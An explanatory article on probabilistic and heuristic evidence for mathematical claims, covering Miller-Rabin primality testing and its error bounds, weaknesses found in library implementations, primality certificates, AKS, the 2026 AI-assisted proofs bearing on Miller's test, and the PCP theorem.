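# Probabilistic and heuristic evidence for mathematical claims made by machines

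## What evidence can there be for a mathematical claim besides a proof?

People have good reason to believe some mathematical statements that nobody has proved, and many whose proofs they have never read. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood had no proof of it in 1922, but they wrote that "there is no reasonable doubt that the theorem is correct" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*). Philosophers call the grounds for such confidence non-deductive. *Non-deductive justification in mathematics* (Paseau 2023) uses the term for any justification of a statement other than a proof of it.

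### Proofs on paper and proofs in code

A deductive proof is an argument whose conclusion must be true if its starting assumptions are. For example, all even numbers greater than 2 are composite (products of smaller numbers), and 1058 is an even number greater than 2, so 1058 is composite. The ultimate assumptions are axioms, which mathematicians adopt without proof, but in practice a proof starts from theorems that others have already proved. A proof therefore guarantees its conclusion only if its assumptions are true and every step follows, and somebody has to check the steps.

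The proofs in journals are informal. They mix ordinary language with symbols and skip steps that a specialist can supply, some of them large. Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, repeats an example from the philosopher Don Fallis. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem depends on the claim that the proof of the first can be carried out inside a formal system, but Gödel never did this in print, and a full proof appeared only decades later. Refereeing does not remove all doubt either. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, a history of how mathematicians have decided that proofs are correct, describes the review of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, the referees reportedly said they were "99% certain" of the proof but could not check all the computations.

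A formal proof is written in an exact language with fixed rules of inference, so that a program can check every step. Philosophers disagree about how formal and informal proofs are related. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) uses the name "Standard View" for the claim that an informal proof is correct exactly when someone could, with enough work, turn it into a formal one. Weatherall and Wolfson argue that this has the order backwards, since logicians designed formal systems to fit arguments that mathematicians already trusted. They still grant that formal correctness tracks informal correctness.

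Lean is a widely used proof assistant, a program in which people (and now AI systems) write formal proofs. Leonardo de Moura launched it at Microsoft Research in 2013. A user states a theorem and then builds the proof, mostly with tactics, which are small programs that fill in steps. Each tactic has to produce a piece of proof in Lean's core language, and a small program called the kernel, which does nothing else, checks the result. A bug in a tactic therefore does not threaten Lean's soundness, as the Lean reference manual points out. The core language is also simple enough that other programmers have written their own checkers. One command lists the axioms a proof relies on. Three are standard, and an unfinished step appears as an extra one. A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the listed axioms, but Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that it cannot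 establish whether the statement is the intended one. A formal statement that misses the mathematician's meaning is called a misformalization.

### Four kinds of evidence short of a checked proof

A reader who has neither worked through a proof of a claim nor run one through a checker may still have other evidence available.

A randomized test uses random choices to give an answer, with a proved limit on how often that answer is wrong. The Miller–Rabin test, for instance, checks for signs that a number is composite using randomly chosen bases, and each check misses a composite number with probability at most 1/4.

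Random choices can also make a proof faster to check. The prover rewrites the proof in a redundant code, in which a single false step would produce errors almost everywhere, and the checker reads a few randomly chosen places. A laptop could then check the result of a calculation far too long for it to repeat.

Heuristic and numerical arguments have no known error rate. A heuristic argument uses an unproved assumption to show that a claim is likely. For example, if the primes behaved like numbers scattered at random with the right density, a large even number would be the sum of two primes in many ways, so Goldbach's conjecture ought to hold. Computers have also provided numerical evidence by confirming the conjecture for every even number up to about 4 × 10¹⁸.

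Finally, a claim can be supported by the word of a source with a good track record, meaning that a large share of its past claims turned out correct. Paseau observes that most people's justification for mathematical beliefs is testimony. For example, they believe Fermat's Last Theorem because reliable sources report that Andrew Wiles proved it. The evidence that Wiles is reliable is partly empirical, since it comes from comparing what he has asserted with the mathematical facts.

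In practice, a claim often comes with a mixture of these kinds of evidence, and it helps to label each one. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (November 2026), a framework for checking research results that AI systems produce, does this for every mathematical claim in a document. It distinguishes general proofs, exact certificates, and numerical evidence with a stated tolerance. An exact certificate is a concrete object that a program has checked in exact arithmetic. For example, two factors greater than 1 whose product is the number in question would certify, without any use of probability, that the number is composite.

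The term "probabilistic proof" covers only the randomized procedures. Hamami, in *Probabilistic Proofs, Lottery Propositions, and Mathematical Knowledge*, gives four conditions for having one: a person has run a randomized algorithm designed to decide the claim, the algorithm has returned yes, a yes could be mistaken, and the person has a bound on the chance of that. The checks of Goldbach's conjecture don't meet the last condition. As Easwaran explains, nobody can say how likely the conjecture would be to pass so many checks if it were false, whereas Miller and Rabin's work gives the probability that a composite number would pass their test.

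### The probabilistic method is something else

The "probabilistic method", which Paul Erdős pioneered, yields ordinary deductive proofs that use probability. People confuse it with probabilistic evidence because the names are similar.

If every pair of eleven points is joined by a line, the lines can be coloured red or blue so that no five points have all ten of their connecting lines in one colour. If a fair coin decides the colour of each line, the chance that the ten lines connecting any particular five points all match is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/512. Eleven points contain 462 sets of five, so the average number of single-coloured sets, taken over all colourings, is 462/512, or about 0.9. Some colouring must have no more than the average, and because the number of single-coloured sets is a whole number, that colouring has none.

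That conclusion is certain, because the argument uses probabilities only to count colourings. A probabilistic proof, by contrast, depends on the results of actual coin tosses, and unlucky tosses could lead to a false conclusion.

### How a necessary truth can have a probability

A whole number greater than 1 is either prime or composite, and no chance event could have made it otherwise, so it is unclear what it means to call a number prime with probability 99.9 percent. The philosopher James Franklin notes that the idea is awkward for statisticians who want probability to concern only random processes or relative frequencies, and even for supporters of non-deductive logic. The claim has two defensible meanings, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

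A proved error bound for a randomized primality test is an upper limit on how often the test gives a wrong answer when it is run many times on the same number with fresh random choices. The bound holds for every number. It describes the procedure, and by itself it does not establish how likely a particular number is to be prime.

Probability can also mean a degree of belief. The digit of π in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰ is fixed, but a person who cannot compute it can reasonably assign a probability of one in ten to its being 7. This probability measures the uncertainty of someone with limited time and computing power, and further calculation can change it.

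This second notion is hard to fit into standard probability theory, which requires a rational person to believe the conclusion of a valid argument at least as strongly as the premises taken together. Whether a number is prime follows from the axioms of arithmetic, so anyone confident of the axioms would have to be equally confident of the right answer for every number, however large. This is known as the problem of logical omniscience. Easwaran remarks that such a person could not do mathematics, because she would already know all the theorems.

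Two proposals loosen the requirement. Daniel Garber suggested treating the statements of interest as unanalysed units, which ignores the logical relations between them. Haim Gaifman would assign probabilities only to a limited set of sentences, perhaps those short enough for a person to grasp, and would require consistency only for deductions that stay within the set. Easwaran thinks neither proposal is fully satisfactory. A proof may consist entirely of graspable sentences and still be so long that a reasonable mathematician remains unsure of its conclusion. But some account of partial belief seems unavoidable, since mathematicians plainly have more confidence in some conjectures than in others and are not irrational for it.

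Programmers and mathematicians often call a number that has passed a randomized primality test "a probable prime", as if this were a special type of number. Easwaran objects that having passed a test is a fact about the number's history, no more mathematical than having been written in red ink. It is better to say that the number is probably a prime.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The two notions meet in Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a degree of belief when evidence comes in. It uses three quantities. The prior is the probability that one gives to a claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of that evidence on the supposition that the claim is true, or on the supposition that it is false. The posterior is the probability of the claim once the evidence is in. For a claim S and evidence T,

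P(S | T) = P(T | S) P(S) / [P(T | S) P(S) + P(T | not S) P(not S)].

Hamami compares the Miller–Rabin test to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an urn holds either only white balls or three black balls for every white one, and only one urn in a thousand is all white. Someone draws five balls, putting each back, and all five are white. A mixed urn would produce this result with probability (1/4)⁵, or 1/1024, which is under a tenth of a percent. The probability that the urn is all white is still only about 51 percent, because so few urns are. Concluding that it is above 99.9 percent would ignore how rare all-white urns are.

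The true figure is about 51 percent. Among a thousand such urns, the single all-white urn is certain to give five white balls, and about one of the 999 mixed urns will do so by luck. The prior of 1/1000 therefore offsets nearly all of the evidence. Five more white balls raise the posterior to roughly 99.9 percent, because the probability of drawing ten white balls from a mixed urn is below one in a million.

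Mathematicians seldom write down their priors, but they act on them all the time. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) describes how plausible arguments often go through with little checking, while surprising ones meet heavy scepticism even when every line turns out to be right. Fukui, a psychiatrist, submitted a long proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. The reviewer did not search for a mistake, but wrote that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one and advised formalizing the argument in Lean. Fukui did, and found a step that the manuscript had never proved, a gap that the reviewer's prior had given good reason to expect but could not locate.

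### Believing a claim, acting on it and building on it

Even a well-founded posterior does not determine how to act on a claim. One can believe the claim as firmly as the evidence warrants, but one must either take an action or not, and the confidence needed depends on how serious an error would be. Deciding how to spend the next month requires rather little. Easwaran notes that mathematicians choosing which conjectures to work on are convinced by heuristic arguments that no journal would accept as proof. Similarly, an analyst will abandon an attempted proof on hearing from set theorists that the standard axioms cannot settle the question, without reading the argument that shows this.

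Using a claim as a premise is more demanding. Any doubt about the premise carries over to each theorem that rests on it alone, and later readers may not know about that doubt. Paseau describes number theorists as close to certain of Goldbach's conjecture, but by mathematical custom they may not simply assume it as they would a proved result. They may instead prove a conditional theorem, which openly takes the conjecture as a hypothesis. Many theorems assumed the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of the primes, in this way. It remained unproved until 20 November 2026, when, as Fukui recounts, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof written with Anthropic's AI model Claude.

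A person might reasonably believe an unchecked theorem from an AI system, and plan a year's research around it, while refusing to cite it as established. Such choices became common in 2026, because machines produced results faster than anyone could check them. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, let groups of AI agents work for a few weeks and estimated that a full review of the output would take months. OpenAI released results on 372 open problems that October, and only 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

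## How does a randomized test show that a number is prime, and how sure can one be?

To make an RSA encryption key, a program has to find two secret primes, each often 1,024 binary digits (about 308 decimal digits) long. Trial division is hopeless at that size, since there are about 10¹⁵⁴ possible divisors to try. Instead, the program tests random odd numbers, usually with the Miller–Rabin test, until one passes. Gary Miller devised the method in the 1970s as a deterministic test, meaning one without random choices, but its correctness depended on an unproved extension of the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rabin's 1980 version used random choices and no longer needed that assumption, as *Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* (2026) recounts.

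### The test, step by step

The test of a number n uses arithmetic modulo n, which keeps only the remainder on division by n, so n − 1 is the same as −1. It relies on two facts about primes. The first, Fermat's little theorem, is that if n is prime and does not divide a, then aⁿ⁻¹ has remainder 1. The second is that if n is prime, only 1 and −1 have square 1, because a prime that divides x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide one of the two factors.

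For an odd number n greater than 3, one round goes as follows.

1. Halve n − 1 until the result is odd. This gives n − 1 = 2ˢ·d, with d odd.
2. Choose a base a at random between 2 and n − 2.
3. Compute aᵈ modulo n. If the result is 1 or n − 1, then n passes the round.
4. Otherwise square the result up to s − 1 times. If n − 1 appears, n passes.
5. If n − 1 never appears, n is composite, and the base a is a *witness* to that.

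A prime n always passes the test. Squaring aᵈ s times gives aⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 modulo n by Fermat's theorem. If aᵈ is not already 1, the value just before the first 1 is a number other than 1 whose square is 1. Because n is prime, that number must be −1.

So a witness is a deductive proof that n is composite, although it doesn't reveal a factor. Only a pass leaves any doubt.

For n = 221, n − 1 = 220 = 2² × 55, so s = 2 and d = 55. With base 174, the first result is 174⁵⁵ ≡ 47, which is neither 1 nor 220. The test allows one squaring, and 47² = 2209 = 10 × 221 − 1, which has remainder 220, so 221 passes. With base 137, the first result is 188 and its square has remainder 205. Neither is 1 or 220, so 137 is a witness that 221 is composite (it is 13 × 17). Only four of the 218 available bases (21, 47, 174 and 200) let 221 pass, so the probability that it passes with a random base is under 2 percent.

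The computation is fast even for huge numbers. A program finds aᵈ by repeated squaring, which for a 1,024-bit number takes about a thousand squarings and at most about a thousand other multiplications. It reduces the result modulo n after each step, so the intermediate results stay small.

### Why at most a quarter of the bases mislead

Suppose that n is a product of different odd primes. It passes the test with base a if aᵈ is 1 modulo every prime factor, or if −1 appears at the same step modulo every prime factor. For example, 221 passes with base 174 because −1 appears after one squaring modulo both 13 and 17. With base 137, −1 never appears modulo 221, because 137 and all its powers have remainder 1 modulo 17.

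Choosing a random base modulo n amounts to choosing a random remainder modulo each prime factor independently. For any one factor, each possible outcome (1 from the start, or −1 at a particular step) has probability at most 1/2. The outcome for each later factor therefore matches the outcome for the first with probability at most 1/2. If n has three or more prime factors, the chance that all the outcomes match is at most 1/4.

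A product of two different primes p and q needs a closer count. If the highest powers of 2 dividing p − 1 and q − 1 differ, a match has probability at most 1/4. If they are the same, a match can have probability up to 1/2, but then at least two thirds of the bases fail Fermat's condition modulo one of the primes, so a random base passes the test with probability at most 1/6. The limit of 1/4 also holds for numbers with repeated prime factors.

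Some composite numbers come close to the limit. The number 12,403 = 79 × 157 passes the test for 3,042 of the bases from 1 to 12,402, or 24.5 percent. For most composites, a far smaller share of bases is misleading.

If the bases for k rounds are chosen independently, a composite number passes every round with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ. This proved error bound is about one in a million for ten rounds and 8 × 10⁻²⁵ for forty.

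### The error bound is not the probability that the number is composite

The chance that a number is composite after passing ten rounds is not necessarily one in a million, because it depends on how common primes were among the numbers that might have been tested, as with the urns in Hamami's comparison.

The prime number theorem gives this prior. Near a large number x, roughly one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026) explains that cryptographers need the theorem to estimate how many random candidates a program will try, on average, before finding a prime. For 1,024-bit numbers, ln x is about 710. Leaving out the even numbers doubles the density, so a random odd number of this size has about a 1 in 355 chance of being prime, and the prior odds are 1 to 354.

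The odds of composite against prime start at 354 to 1. A prime always passes a round, and a composite passes with probability at most 1/4, so by Bayes' theorem each passed round divides these odds by at least 4. After k passed rounds they are at most 354/4ᵏ.

By this calculation, the probability that the number is composite could be as high as 98.9 percent after one round. It takes five rounds to ensure that the number is more likely to be prime than composite. After ten rounds, the limit on the probability that it is composite is about 1 in 3,000, which is 354 times the one in a million that one might assume. After forty rounds, the limit is 3 × 10⁻²².

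These limits are sound but very pessimistic, because they treat every composite as if it had as many misleading bases as the worst one. In 1993 Ivan Damgård, Peter Landrock and Carl Pomerance worked out what happens on average. They considered a program that picks random odd numbers of b bits and returns the first one to pass t rounds, and they bounded the probability that it returns a composite. For one round the probability is below

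b² · 4^(2 − √b).

With b = 1,024, this bound is 2²⁰ × 4⁻³⁰ = 2⁻⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion. They also proved a bound for t rounds, b^(3/2) · 2ᵗ · t^(−1/2) · 4^(2 − √(tb)), which holds when t is between 3 and b/9, or when t = 2 and b is at least 88.

| Rounds passed | Greatest chance that a composite passes | Limit on the probability of "composite", worst-case reasoning | The same limit, average-case reasoning |
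|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.989 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁵³ |
| 40 | 8.3 × 10⁻²⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻²² | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰⁵ |

The last two columns give upper bounds on the same probability for a random 1,024-bit odd number. They differ greatly because large composites with many misleading bases are so rare that a random search almost never finds one. Even the bound in the last column is loose for a single round. For 600-bit numbers, Damgård, Landrock and Pomerance obtained a bound of 2⁻⁷⁵ by a more detailed calculation, while the simple formula gives only about 2⁻²⁷.

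Software usually begins by discarding numbers with small prime factors, which raises the prior probability that a remaining number is prime. Among 1,024-bit numbers with no prime factor under 1,000, about one in 58 is prime. None of this helps with a number that someone else supplied, because its prior is unknown and it may have been deliberately chosen from the rare composites that are unusually likely to pass the test.

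### What the guarantee needs

The bound of 4⁻ᵏ applies when the number is fixed first and the program then picks its bases at random. Each composite passes the test with at most a quarter of the possible bases, but this does not imply that at most a quarter of composites pass with a given base, or that a fixed list of bases will detect every composite. For example, 2,047 = 23 × 89 passes with base 2, so a program that used only base 2 would always call it prime.

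*Bridging Number-Theoretic Primality Testing And Algorithmic Optimization* notes that using the first twelve primes as bases gives an exact test for 64-bit numbers. But W. R. Alford, Andrew Granville and Carl Pomerance proved in 1994 that no finite list of bases works for all numbers. In 1995 François Arnault constructed a 397-digit composite that passes the test for every prime base below 307. He chose its prime factors so that, for each of these bases, −1 appears at the same step modulo all of them.

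Programs rarely use truly random bases. They take them from a pseudorandom generator, which computes a random-looking sequence from a starting value called a seed. Relying on the error bound therefore also means assuming that the number being tested is unrelated to that sequence. This is very plausible if the seed is secret and the generator is good, but nobody has proved it.

The code and the hardware also have to work. Suppose a bug or memory fault has a one-in-a-billion chance of making the program return "prime" for a composite. After fifteen rounds, the mathematical bound is slightly below one in a billion, and further rounds hardly reduce the total risk.

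### Composites made to pass

In *Prime and Prejudice* (2018), Martin Albrecht, Jake Massimo, Kenneth Paterson and Juraj Somorovsky examined how the primality tests in widely used cryptographic libraries perform when an adversary chooses the number. They found that many of the tests could be made to accept a composite number as prime.

Cryptlib, LibTomCrypt, WolfSSL and a JavaScript library took their bases from short fixed lists, and the researchers built composites that always passed. GNU GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, used a pseudorandom generator, but its bases were predictable, so the researchers could build 1,024-bit composites that always passed the recommended minimum number of rounds.

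OpenSSL, which secures much of the web's traffic, chose its bases unpredictably but by default ran only two rounds of the test on 2,048-bit numbers. Two rounds are ample for a random number of that size, for which the average-case formula gives an error probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁶. But if an attacker designs a composite to have as many misleading bases as possible, only the worst-case bound of 1/4² applies. OpenSSL therefore accepted some 2,048-bit composites with probability 1/16, although its documentation gave an error rate of 2⁻⁸⁰.

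An attacker can exploit such a number. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, two parties agree on a secret over an open line by calculating modulo a large prime, which often comes from a server or is built into their software. If that number is actually a product of suitable smaller primes, whoever planted it can solve the underlying problem modulo each factor separately and read the traffic.

Several of the developers have since changed their tests. Apple, whose library had a similar weakness, switched to pseudorandom bases in 2018. In 2020, Massimo and Paterson designed a simpler test that guarantees an error probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸ for every input, and OpenSSL adopted it in version 3.0. The test runs 64 rounds on numbers of up to 2,048 bits and 128 on larger ones, and programmers cannot choose fewer. GMP now begins with the Baillie–PSW test, which combines a Miller–Rabin round to base 2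 with a test of a different type. *Prime and Prejudice* also recommended this combination. No composite below 2⁶⁴ passes it, and nobody has found a larger one that does, but it has no proved error bound for larger numbers. The evidence for it at those sizes is heuristic and numerical, so a pass is not a probabilistic proof in Hamami's sense.

### Certificates of primality

A certificate of primality is a short list of numbers from which anyone can verify that n is prime. Vaughan Pratt described the simplest kind in 1975. It consists of a base g and the prime factors of n − 1. The verifier checks that, modulo n, gⁿ⁻¹ is 1 and g raised to the power (n − 1)/q is not 1 for any prime factor q of n − 1.

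The next prime after 221 is 223, and 222 = 2 × 3 × 37. With g = 3, the verifier finds that 3²²² ≡ 1 modulo 223, while 3¹¹¹ ≡ 222, 3⁷⁴ ≡ 183 and 3⁶ ≡ 60. The powers of 3 therefore take 222 different remainders before they repeat. These remainders share no factor with 223, and there are only 222 nonzero remainders, so no number between 1 and 223 divides 223. If 37 were too large to recognize as a prime, the certificate would include a smaller certificate for it.

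Finding such a certificate requires factoring n − 1, which is usually infeasible for a number of cryptographic size. Elliptic-curve certificates, developed from the mid-1980s, avoid this difficulty by replacing n − 1 with the number of points on an elliptic curve modulo n, which varies from curve to curve. A program can try random curves until it finds one whose point count is easy enough to factor. Unlucky choices of curve can lengthen the search but cannot make the certificate wrong. People have used this method to prove that numbers with tens of thousands of digits are prime.

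A Miller–Rabin run does not produce a proof of primality that others can check. A list of the bases used is not convincing by itself, since a dishonest person could have picked misleading ones. A doubter has to run the test again with fresh random bases, although this takes little computation.

### AKS

In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found the first unconditional, deterministic primality test that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of digits. The AKS test starts from the fact that (X + 1)ⁿ and Xⁿ + 1 have the same coefficients modulo n when n is prime but not when n is composite. For n = 3, the expansion of (X + 1)ⁿ is X³ + 3X² + 3X + 1, and the two middle terms vanish modulo 3. For n = 4, the expansion includes the term 6X², which becomes 2X² modulo 4.

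Writing out all the coefficients would take longer than trial division. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena showed that it is enough to compare remainders after dividing the polynomials by Xʳ − 1, for one fairly small r, and to repeat this with a modest number of constants in place of 1. The running time of their first version grew roughly as L¹² for a number with L binary digits. Hendrik Lenstra and Carl Pomerance later reduced it to about L⁶ (Shunia, 2026, *Deterministic Polynomial-Time Primality Testing with a Single Binomial Congruence*). These exponents leave out factors that grow more slowly than any power of L. Daniel Bernstein developed a related randomized method that takes about L⁴ and proves primality with certainty, because chance affects only how long it runs.

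AKS settled an important theoretical question, but it is too slow for generating keys. One Miller–Rabin round takes about L².

### Miller's test before and after November 2026

Miller's deterministic test performs the same calculation as Miller–Rabin but tries every base up to a limit that depends on n. It is correct if every composite has a witness below the limit. The proof that every composite has such a witness depends on where the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions lie.

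A Dirichlet L-function is a sum 1 + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …, in which the weights χ are periodic and satisfy χ(ab) = χ(a)χ(b). Naru News' *What is the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives an example in which χ(n) is +1 if n leaves remainder 1 after division by 4, −1 if it leaves remainder 3, and 0 if n is even. If all the weights are 1, the sum is the Riemann zeta function. The generalized Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the nontrivial zeros of these functions, which are complex numbers, have real part 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis is the same claim for the zeta function alone.

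If the zeros lie far enough to the left, every composite n has a small witness. The bases for which a composite n passes the test all belong to a subgroup, a set that is closed under multiplication modulo n, and the subgroup doesn't contain every base that shares no factor with n. Some set of weights χ equals 1 throughout the subgroup but not everywhere outside it. If n passed for every base up to a limit B, χ would be 1 at every prime up to B. But zeros that far to the left force the weights at the primes to cancel out while the primes are still small, so B cannot be large.

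Assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis, Hugh Montgomery proved that the limit on the bases to be tested is at most a constant times (ln n)², and Eric Bach showed in 1990 that the constant can be 2. *Improved average and almost-all bounds for G(n)* (Bellotti, 2026) reviews these results. For a 1,024-bit number, the limit is about one million. Only the roughly 79,000 primes below it need to be tested as bases, because a subgroup that contains these primes also contains their products. The whole test takes about L⁴ steps.

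The theorem behind the test was conditional until late 2026, when two results on the zeros of L-functions changed that. In October OpenAI published a proof that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with real part above 7/8. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) shows how this follows from a bound on a larger family, the Hecke L-functions. Human experts had worked through the proof by 19 October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

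This was enough to make a version of Miller's test unconditional. If no zero has a real part above θ, the standard argument shows that every composite n has a witness below a constant times (ln n) to the power 1/(1 − θ). The exponent is 2 for θ = 1/2 and 8 for θ = 7/8. For θ = 7/8, the test tries about (ln n)⁸ bases and takes about (ln n)² steps for each. The total is about (ln n)¹⁰ steps, which is polynomial but slower than the best version of AKS.

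The November result restored Miller's original limit, because Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis also proves the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The Riemann hypothesis alone does not cover the weights that Miller's test needs. Naru News reported that, as of 26 November, the groups behind Lean and its mathematical library had certified only the Riemann hypothesis part, but other checks had covered both. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) describes a complete check of all 175,187 files, finished on 21 November, which found no errors and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, and six different kernels accepted it the next day. *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu 2026) turns this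 version into a conventional proof that cites only the existing literature.

Miller's test with bases up to 2(ln n)² is therefore now an unconditional primality test with a running time of about L⁴. A related theorem of Youness Lamzouri, Xiannan Li and Kannan Soundararajan, which Bellotti also cites, is now also unconditional. It halves the limit on the bases to (ln n)² for any n of at least 3,000 with no prime factor below (ln n)².

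Some other conditional tests have not benefited in the same way. Shunia's new deterministic test, for example, uses Dedekind zeta functions, which belong to number systems larger than the rationals. In October, Cureton and Thorner proved that none of these functions has a zero with real part above 31/32, and from this Shunia obtains a running time of about L³². The running time would fall to about L⁶ if the generalized hypothesis held for these functions, but the November theorem covers only Dirichlet L-functions.

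| Method | What a verdict of "prime" is worth | Approximate running time |
|---|---|---|
| Miller–Rabin, k rounds | a composite passes with probability at most 4⁻ᵏ | k × L² |
| Miller's test, October 2026 result | certain | L¹⁰ |
| Miller's test, November 2026 result | certain | L⁴ |
| AKS, Lenstra and Pomerance's version | certain | L⁶ |
| Bernstein's method | certain, but the running time varies | L⁴ |

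### Why software still uses random bases

Key Material says the proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis means "nothing at all" for cryptography. Leech and colleagues had drawn much the same conclusion about the October theorem, because the randomized algorithms it makes deterministic are already fast in their random form.

To confirm a 1,024-bit prime, Miller's test needs about 79,000 exponentiations, while forty rounds of Miller–Rabin need forty. If each exponentiation takes half a millisecond, Miller's test takes about 40 seconds and Miller–Rabin takes 0.02 seconds. The extra work would remove a chance of error that is already below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ for a random candidate.

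The longer calculation might even make the verdict less reliable, because a hardware fault has about two thousand times as many opportunities to occur. The result is also "certain", as the table puts it, only if the theorem behind the method is true. Someone who saw a one-in-a-billion chance of a mistake in a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis would have better reason to trust forty random rounds, whose error bound can be proved in a page or two of elementary algebra.

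A certificate is worth computing when people who did not generate the prime must rely on it, or when the prime will stay in use for decades. For example, a standards body that publishes a prime for everyone's key exchange can attach an elliptic-curve certificate, which each user can verify without trusting the body's random numbers or computers.

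## Can a long proof be checked by reading only a few random places in it?

Spot checks of an ordinary proof are nearly useless. Suppose a proof has 10,000 lines and exactly one is wrong. A reader who picks 30 lines at random finds the error with probability 30/10,000, or 0.3 percent. The reader would have to read 9,900 lines to find it with 99 percent probability.

In the early 1990s computer scientists showed that a program can rewrite any formal proof so that it can be checked by reading a few random bits. Arora's survey of this work, *How NP Got a New Definition*, gives the example of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that fills several thousand pages. After the rewriting, a sceptic who examines 300 bits would accept an incorrect proof with probability about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The rewritten format has to make every incorrect proof look wrong in many places, however its author tries to hide the error.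 Copying the bad line throughout the text would not achieve this, Arora points out, because the author could hand over a text without the copies.

### What the PCP theorem states

The standard definitions come from *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs* (Arora and Safra, 1998). A verifier is a randomized program that receives a statement and can look up single bits of a string offered as a proof of that statement. Each look-up is called a query. Completeness means that every true statement has a proof string that the verifier accepts whatever random choices it makes. The soundness error is the highest probability that the verifier accepts a false statement, over all strings that could be offered as proof. As with the Miller–Rabin test, the probability is taken over the verifier's random choices.

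The theorem is about NP, the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. One such problem is whether a given statement has a proof of at most n bits from the standard axioms of set theory, since the proof itself is the certificate.

The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") states that a problem is in NP exactly when it has a polynomial-time verifier that

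- uses at most a constant times log n random bits on an input of size n,
- makes a constant number of queries, which does not grow with n, and
- has perfect completeness and a soundness error of at most 1/2.

In symbols, NP = PCP(log n, 1). The limit on random bits also keeps the proof string short. With c·log₂ n random bits, the verifier has only nᶜ possible runs, and each reads a few places, so across all runs it can read only polynomially many places in the string.

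Arora and Safra proved that a little over √(log n) queries are enough. Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy then reduced the number to a constant, relying heavily on the earlier paper while it was still unpublished. Johan Håstad later reduced it to three bits with a soundness error of about 1/2, although his verifier occasionally rejects a correct proof.

### A construction with a fixed number of queries

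The full proof is long, but a weaker version is short enough to follow. In that version, the proof string is extremely long, but checking it still takes only a fixed number of queries.

The construction starts from a system of quadratic equations in which every quantity is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. A program can turn the task of checking a formal proof of a given length into such a system. The unknowns are the bits of the proof and the intermediate bits of the check, and each elementary step of the check gives an equation. For example, a step that sets c to "a and b" becomes c + ab = 0. The statement has a formal proof of that length exactly when the system has a solution.

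An ordinary certificate would list the solution u = (u₁, …, uₙ). The Hadamard encoding instead lists the sum u₁x₁ + … + uₙxₙ, modulo 2, for every string x of n bits. If u is 101, the sums for x = 000, 001, and so on through 111 are 01011010. If u is 111, they are 01101001. These two solutions differ in one bit out of three, but their encodings differ in four places out of eight. The encodings of any two different solutions differ in exactly half their places.

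A dishonest prover may supply a table f that encodes nothing at all. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a way to detect this with three queries. The verifier chooses random strings x and y and checks that

f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y),

where x + y means addition bit by bit. A genuine encoding always passes, because its entries are values of a linear function. If a table fails with a probability γ below 1/6, it differs from some genuine encoding in at most a fraction 2γ of its places.

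The lecture notes *CS294 CSP Lecture4* prove this with a majority vote. For each x, each y casts the vote f(x + y) + f(y), and g(x) is the more common value. Wherever f(x) and g(x) disagree, at least half the choices of y make the test fail, so they disagree in at most a fraction 2γ of places. Two choices y and z give the same vote unless one of two random linearity tests fails, so for every x at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the votes agree with g(x). For any x and x′, a random y gives f(x + y) + f(y) as a vote for g(x), f(x + x′ + y) + f(x + y) as a vote for g(x′), and f(x + x′ + y) + f(y) as a vote for g(x + x′). The chance that at least one of these votes is wrong is at most 6γ, which is less than 1, so for some y all three are right. The first two votes add up to the third, so g(x) + g(x′) = g(x + x′) and g is linear.

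The same trick protects individual look-ups. A prover might have altered the entry f(x) that the verifier needs. Instead of reading f(x) directly, the verifier computes f(x + y) + f(y) for a random y. This uses two random places in the table and gives the correct value unless one of them has been altered.

Quadratic equations also contain products, so the prover supplies a second table, h, which is the Hadamard encoding of all n² products uᵢuⱼ. One pass of the verifier has three steps.

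1. Run the linearity test on both tables. This takes six queries.
2. Choose random x and y and check that f(x) times f(y) equals the entry of h for the matrix with entries xᵢyⱼ. With the protected look-up in h, this takes four queries. If h encodes anything other than the products of the bits in f, the two sides differ with probability at least 1/4.
3. Toss a coin for each equation, add up the equations that come up heads, and use h to check the resulting single equation. This takes two queries.

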